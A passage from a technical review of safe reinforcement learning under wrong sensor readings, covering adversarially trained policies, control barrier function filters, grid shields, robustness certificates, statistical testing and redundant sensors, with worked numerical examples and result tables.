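In the retest, the regularized policy earned a reward of 553 on Drone-Run, against 1,137 for the undefended policy. Fan and colleagues do not name the variant, but it was probably the one trained with maximum-cost readings, which had also lost 36% of its reward on this task in 2022. Reward on Run mainly measures distance covered, so the drone flew at roughly half the speed it reached under the undefended policy. A drone flying at half the speed limit has little trouble staying under it when a reading is off by 0.10. The regularized policy's zero cost may therefore be due more to its low speed than to its smoothness.

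That would be a large loss for the margin gained. In the simple speed example, allowing for an error of 0.10 means driving at 1.40 instead of 1.50, which reduces the distance covered by about 7%. The real drone task is harder because every reading may be wrong at once, but a loss of 51% leaves much room for improvement.

Slower car policies trained with FOCOPS come closer to gaining robustness with little loss of reward. On Car-Run they earned between 721 and 794, against 853 for the undefended PPO-Lagrangian policy, a loss of 7% to 15%. A safety margin of this kind protects against errors up to a certain size and then fails gradually. Fan and colleagues found no violations at perturbation budgets up to 0.10, even when the search for perturbations used the policies' own networks. At 0.20 the cost rose to between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the faster policy.

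How safe FOCOPS is remains unclear from these figures, because undefended FOCOPS policies had Car-Run costs of 25 to 27 at a budget of 0.05 in 2022. The 2022 search used learned cost and reward estimates, which may have made it stronger. Some of the slower policies in 2026 may also have been adversarially trained, since their reward per step covers the range of both undefended and adversarially trained policies in the 2022 study.

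Adversarial training reduced the reward by 10% to 56% with PPO-Lagrangian, and the largest reductions were on the Circle tasks. With FOCOPS on Car-Circle, however, training against the maximum-reward perturbation left the reward at 306, compared with 304 without it, and cut the highest cost from 49 to 1.6. The undefended FOCOPS policy earned much less than the PPO-Lagrangian one, so it probably had less reward from risky behavior to lose.

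Neither study included a control policy trained on correct readings with a lower speed threshold or a narrower permitted region. Without that control, readers can't tell how much of the protection comes from the search for harmful readings and how much a developer could get from stricter limits alone.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made training against wrong readings cheaper and easier to tune. Some adversarial methods train the adversary as a second policy in alternation with the first, which doubles the number of steps in the simulator. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid the extra steps by charging the adversary for departing from a reference distribution, such as one that treats all readings in the budget as equally likely. With a standard form of this charge (the KL divergence), and leaving out the reward for random actions, the most harmful choice has a simple formula:

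$$\nu(\tilde s\,|\,s) \propto p(\tilde s\,|\,s)\, \exp\!\big(-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)}[Q_r(s,a)]/\alpha\big).$$

Here $p$ is the reference distribution and $\alpha$ is the size of the penalty. Readings that lead to low expected reward become more likely, and the software needs only the policy's own reward estimate to find them. The objective contains no safety cost. Replacing $-Q_r$ with $+Q_c$ would favour readings that lead to violations, but any error in the cost estimate would then affect which readings are favoured.

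Developers usually find the penalty weight $\beta$ by trial and error. Andam and colleagues point out that a fixed weight is equivalent to a Lagrange multiplier that never changes. Their method sets a minimum for the reward under the worst readings, raises the weight when the policy falls below it, and lowers the weight otherwise. This is the PPO-Lagrangian rule applied to robustness. The method constrains only reward, and a robot can keep its reward under wrong readings by breaking the speed limit, so a safe RL version would also have to constrain the cost under those readings.

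TCRL, by Xu and colleagues, constrains an estimate of the perturbed cost, while Chung and Zhang's adversarially trained voltage controller has no separate cost limit.

Other robust safe RL methods deal with disturbances to the physical system. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with constrained policies and a safety filter on eleven simulated locomotion tasks. To make the comparison robust, it trains the competing methods against an adversary that disturbs the dynamics. A pushed robot can observe that it has moved and correct its course, but a robot with a biased sensor receives no signal that its readings are wrong. Good results under pushes therefore do not show that a policy would stay safe with wrong readings.

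## Safety filters and certificates that read the same sensors

A developer can train a policy on perturbed observations, or leave it unchanged and have a safety filter check its actions. The filter can be a short program based on physics, which is easier to analyse than a neural network. But it usually uses the same sensors as the policy, so one wrong reading can cause errors in both.

### How a filter checks an action

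The simplest filter, often called a shield, simulates the proposed action one step ahead. If the predicted state breaks a limit, the shield substitutes another action, such as braking or doing nothing. A one-step forecast can be too short for a car that needs many steps to stop.

A control barrier function deals with this by limiting how fast the system may approach the boundary. The designer chooses a function $h(x)$ that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and a rate $\alpha$. The filter accepts an action $u$ in state $x$ only if

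$$\dot h(x,u) + \alpha\,h(x) \ge 0,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under that action. Far from the boundary $h$ is large, so the system may approach quickly. At the boundary $h$ is zero, so it may not go any further. If the condition holds at every moment, a system that starts in a safe state stays safe. When the policy's action fails the test, the filter carries out the closest action that passes.

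Suppose a robot has to stay at least 0.5 metres from a wall and its controller directly sets its approach speed $v$. If $p$ is the distance to the wall, then $h = p - 0.5$ and $\dot h = -v$. When $\alpha$ is 1 per second, the condition becomes $v \le p - 0.5$. The robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second from 1.5 metres away, but at only 0.1 metres per second from 0.6 metres.

If the sensor reads 0.3 metres too far, the robot at 0.6 metres appears to be at 0.9, and the filter allows 0.4 metres per second, four times the safe speed. If the policy keeps driving forward, the robot can continue until the reading approaches 0.5 metres and the true distance approaches 0.2. That would put it about 0.3 metres inside the forbidden zone even though the filter worked as designed.

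### The price of a known error

If the designer knows that the measured distance $\hat p$ is never off by more than $e$, the filter can require $v \le \hat p - 0.5 - e$. With an error bound of 0.3 metres, the robot stops at a reading of 0.8. Its true distance is then between 0.5 and 1.1 metres, so it is safe but may be too far away to do its job.

The same calculation applies to a voltage shield. Suppose the true voltage is 1.048, the meter reads 1.038, and the policy proposes a tap change that adds 0.00625. The shield predicts 1.044 and approves, but the true voltage rises to 1.054, above the limit of 1.05. With a known error bound of 0.01, the shield would have to keep its predictions between 0.96 and 1.04, which would block this tap change but also remove a fifth of the permitted band. At an error bound of 0.05, the band shrinks to a single value.

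A margin also fails when the sensor misses an obstacle completely. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) notes that barrier filters then lack the obstacle information they need. It proposes adding a safety term to the training reward to teach a policy that observes only its own state and goal to stay away from obstacles. Such a policy still cannot react to a pedestrian who steps out in an unexpected place.

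### A shield under a learned grid policy

Malik (2026), in the preprint *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, added a shield to a policy that manages line loads. The policy proposes either no action or the disconnection of one line. The shield simulates the next step and blocks the action if any line would exceed a threshold, which is 100% of capacity in the main text and 98% in the appendix. In the main text, the shield then searches for the closest safe action, but in the appendix it takes no action.

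Malik trained the policies with PPO on a 14-bus grid in Grid2Op and limited each run to 200 steps, or almost 17 hours at five minutes per step. Without disturbances, the shield raised average survival from 164 to 188 steps. In the next test, Malik forced a line out of service. The table gives averages over 20 runs and includes a two-level policy whose upper level proposes switching goals.

| Controller | Steps survived | Highest line load | Blocked actions per run |
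|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

In the second row, the highest load averaged 114% with the shield in place, which contradicts Malik's description of safety as a hard constraint that holds regardless of the policy's quality. This is probably because a shield that can only refuse actions cannot relieve a line that an outage has already overloaded. In the third row, the shield stepped in only once every four runs, so the policy must account for most of the improvement.

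Malik then moved the policies to a 118-bus grid without retraining. The plain policy survived all 200 steps with a highest load of 88%, compared with 87% for the two-level policy with a filter, a difference too small to show that the filter helped.

In all of these tests, the controllers received the complete, correct state of the grid, and only the grid itself was disturbed. A meter that reads too low would cause errors in the shield's simulation, just as it does in the dispatcher's forecast in the earlier example. The preprint doesn't discuss this problem, and its inconsistent descriptions and leftover instructions to replace the figures are further reasons for caution.

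### Filters that allow for measurement error

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduced a stricter barrier condition that accounts for measurement error up to a known bound. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tested this condition on a Segway that estimated its state with an onboard stereo camera. A measurement-robust barrier function keeps the true state safe, but one may not exist when errors are large. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proposed a version that designers can build from any ordinary barrier function. Its two settings do not adjust to the size of the error, so a designer can easily make it too weak or too cautious.

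Another approach accepts only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the sensor reading. This can make a robot slow down or stop when no steering direction meets that condition. If the robot faces a pillar and its sideways position is uncertain, for example, it may need to steer left from one possible position and right from another.

Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, proposed a compromise in which the filter assumes the worst case for the part of the condition that does not depend on the action, but evaluates the effect of the action only at the estimated state. After choosing an action, the filter can check whether it is safe for every possible state. The guarantee holds only when this check passes, and the paper gives no pass rate. In a second version, a neural network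 replaces the worst-case calculation, which makes the filter faster and less cautious but removes the guarantee.

The filters were tested on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables and an obstacle of radius 0.25 metres. Each setting had 1,000 runs, each with a random bias held constant throughout the run.

| Filter | Unsafe runs, error up to 0.10 | Unsafe runs, error up to 0.30 | Time per step |
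|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 81.9% | 0.01 ms |
| Ordinary barrier function | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0.47 ms |
| Robust version, weaker setting | 0% | 15.5% | 0.51 ms |
| Robust version, stronger setting | 0% | 3.8% | 0.59 ms |
| Safe for every possible state | 0% | 0% | 45.28 ms |
| Compromise, calculated | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Compromise, learned | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The ordinary filter handled small errors but failed in more than a sixth of runs with the larger ones. Even with no unsafe runs in 1,000, the true rate could still be about 0.3%. The biases were random rather than chosen to be the most harmful, and the robust filters were given the exact error bound.

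Rober and colleagues then tested the learned filter on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, which had to pass two obstacles using only its own position estimate. The robot underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18%, and they added a sideways bias of 15 centimetres. It collided in three of ten runs with an ordinary barrier filter and in none of ten with the learned one. If the two filters were equally safe, all three collisions would happen with the ordinary one by chance about one time in ten.

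The error bound on the real robot had to grow with distance travelled, since an 18% error amounts to 0.9 metres after 5 metres. The researchers knew the size of the error from earlier trials, but a developer elsewhere would have to measure it. The controllers under the filters were simple goal-seeking controllers, not learned policies.

A margin also works only if the actuators are strong enough to respond in time. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) accounts for actuator limits and proves that the true state is safe as long as the estimated state stays within a tightened safe set. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) identifies systems with many variables or incomplete observations as the main obstacle to scaling up Lyapunov and barrier methods, and camera-based policies have both problems.

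### Certificates for a finished policy

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can make a policy unsafe or make it exceed its cost limit. The smoothness bounds of Liu and colleagues were meant to provide such a proof, but they are too loose to certify a useful policy. Other researchers have tried adding noise, searching through possible futures and computing unsafe starting states.

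*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds fresh Gaussian noise to every observation before the policy receives it. The noise blurs the difference between a correct reading and a slightly wrong one, which limits how much the error can change the outcome. *CROP* (2021) uses related methods, and both certify a minimum total reward. The same argument can bound the probability of an unsafe run. If that probability is $p$ with correct readings, errors can raise it to at most

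$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\epsilon$ is the combined Euclidean length of all errors in the run. Suppose $p$ is 1% and $\sigma$ is 0.2. If one reading is off by 0.05 at a single step, the bound is 1.9%. If it is off by 0.05 at each of 300 steps, $\epsilon$ is $0.05\sqrt{300} \approx 0.87$ and the bound is 98%. The certificate is therefore useful against a brief glitch but nearly worthless against a lasting bias.

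In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) extended these certificates to risk-averse measures of reward. They tested the certificates on balancing a pole, landing a simulated spacecraft and deciding when to repair a machine with ten levels of wear. Moderately risk-averse training raised the certified reward, but too much risk aversion lowered it again. A cautious policy repaired the machine earlier, so a misread level of wear was less likely to change its decision.

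A reward certificate is little evidence of safety, and the added noise can itself make a policy exceed its cost limit, as random noise did in tests by Liu and colleagues.

In *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022) certified safety directly for a simulated car that finds other vehicles in an image.

1. It bounds how far any image change within the budget can shift the estimated positions of the other vehicles.
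2. From these bounds, it finds every action that the policy might then choose.
3. It simulates each of these actions and repeats the process from the resulting states, which produces a tree of possible futures.
4. If no branch reaches an unsafe state, it certifies the budget and tries a larger one.

The certificate covers every perturbation within the budget, including errors that build up over several steps. It requires a deterministic simulator, a known starting state and a small set of discrete actions. Demonstrations covered three highway scenarios over 5, 10 and 15 steps. At 10 steps, the method explored fewer than one in 10,000 nodes of the full tree, because most perturbations left the action unchanged. Policies without special training, and those with standard adversarial training, received no meaningful certificate. A 15-step proof from one starting state also falls far short of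 certifying a whole journey.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) computes all starting states from which sensor error within a given bound could cause a failure within a fixed time. Every other starting state is safe for that time. The method needs a model of the dynamics and a fixed controller. For a neural network, it uses a range that contains all possible outputs, so it may reject safe states but never accepts unsafe ones.

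One of their examples is a taxiing aircraft described by three variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has a million points in that case, but $10^{24}$ with twelve variables. Rober and colleagues excluded a filter based on the same mathematics from their 12-variable test because it does not scale to that size.

Network size is another limit. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) describes a related technique as practical for networks of hundreds of neurons and calls direct verification of planners with millions intractable. It instead verifies a small controller that follows the large planner's path. Proving only that each action is stable would be easier, but *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) warns that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as small errors accumulate.

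Statistical tests work for networks of any size but give weaker guarantees. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) ran each policy 10,000 times per noise setting. It counted a run as a failure if the policy did not complete its task or exceeded a cost budget, then calculated an upper bound on the failure rate that holds with 90% confidence across the settings. In a simulated driving task, 3.7% of PPO-Lagrangian runs exceeded the budget with correct readings. Random noise of 5% of each reading's range raised this to 18.5% and raised the share of runs that did not complete the task from 10% to 83%.

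An ordinary PPO policy exceeded the budget in 14.6% of runs with the same noise, so the constrained policy had lost its safety advantage. The budget was 100, four times the limit used in training, which makes the constrained policy look better than it is. Each result comes from a single trained policy.

Such a certificate applies only to the noise used in the test, and certifying a very low failure rate takes many runs. If no run fails, 45 runs are enough to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, but showing that it is below one in a million takes about 2.3 million.

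### Independent sensors and implausible readings

Nearly all of these methods need a bound on the sensor error, and a broken sensor's error may exceed any bound. Adding a second, independent sensor can restore the bound. Suppose a robot has two distance sensors, each accurate to 0.1 metres when it works, and at most one has failed. The shorter of the two readings is never more than 0.1 metres too long, because it cannot exceed the working sensor's reading. A filter that uses the shorter reading and subtracts 0.1 metres therefore stays safe however badly one sensor fails. The robot may stop needlessly, and a sensor stuck at zero would keep it from moving.

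Voltage has upper and lower limits, so a shield needs at least three meters, just as the bad-data check described earlier does. If the three are equally accurate, a fault of just under 1.8% in one of them could pass that check. It would shift their average by only 0.6%, so a margin of about 0.006, plus an allowance for ordinary noise, would cover it.

Detection alone would miss small or gradual errors, as in the home-battery test described earlier. An alarm that reacts only to jumps of more than 0.2 metres misses a drift of 0.01 metres per step, which adds up to a metre after 100 steps. A cross-check catches large errors and a margin has to cover the rest, so the margin must be at least as large as the biggest error that the cross-check misses.

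Detection also needs a safe response. A slow robot can usually stop, but a car in fast traffic may not be able to, and a load-shedding controller has only seconds to act.

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support independent sensing only indirectly, since they did not compare a constrained policy with and without a second sensor. Motion-capture cameras recorded the four-legged robot's true path and revealed the drift in its own estimate, but the robot could not use the recording during the run. The 2026 navigation test described earlier showed that repeated scans by one sensor do not remove a persistent bias. In the 2026 grid study, also described earlier, Hu and colleagues improved control by adding a forecast, which is a partly independent source of information.

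A second sensor helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. Two cameras behind the same dirty windscreen can agree and both be wrong, as can two meters that share a faulty transformer.
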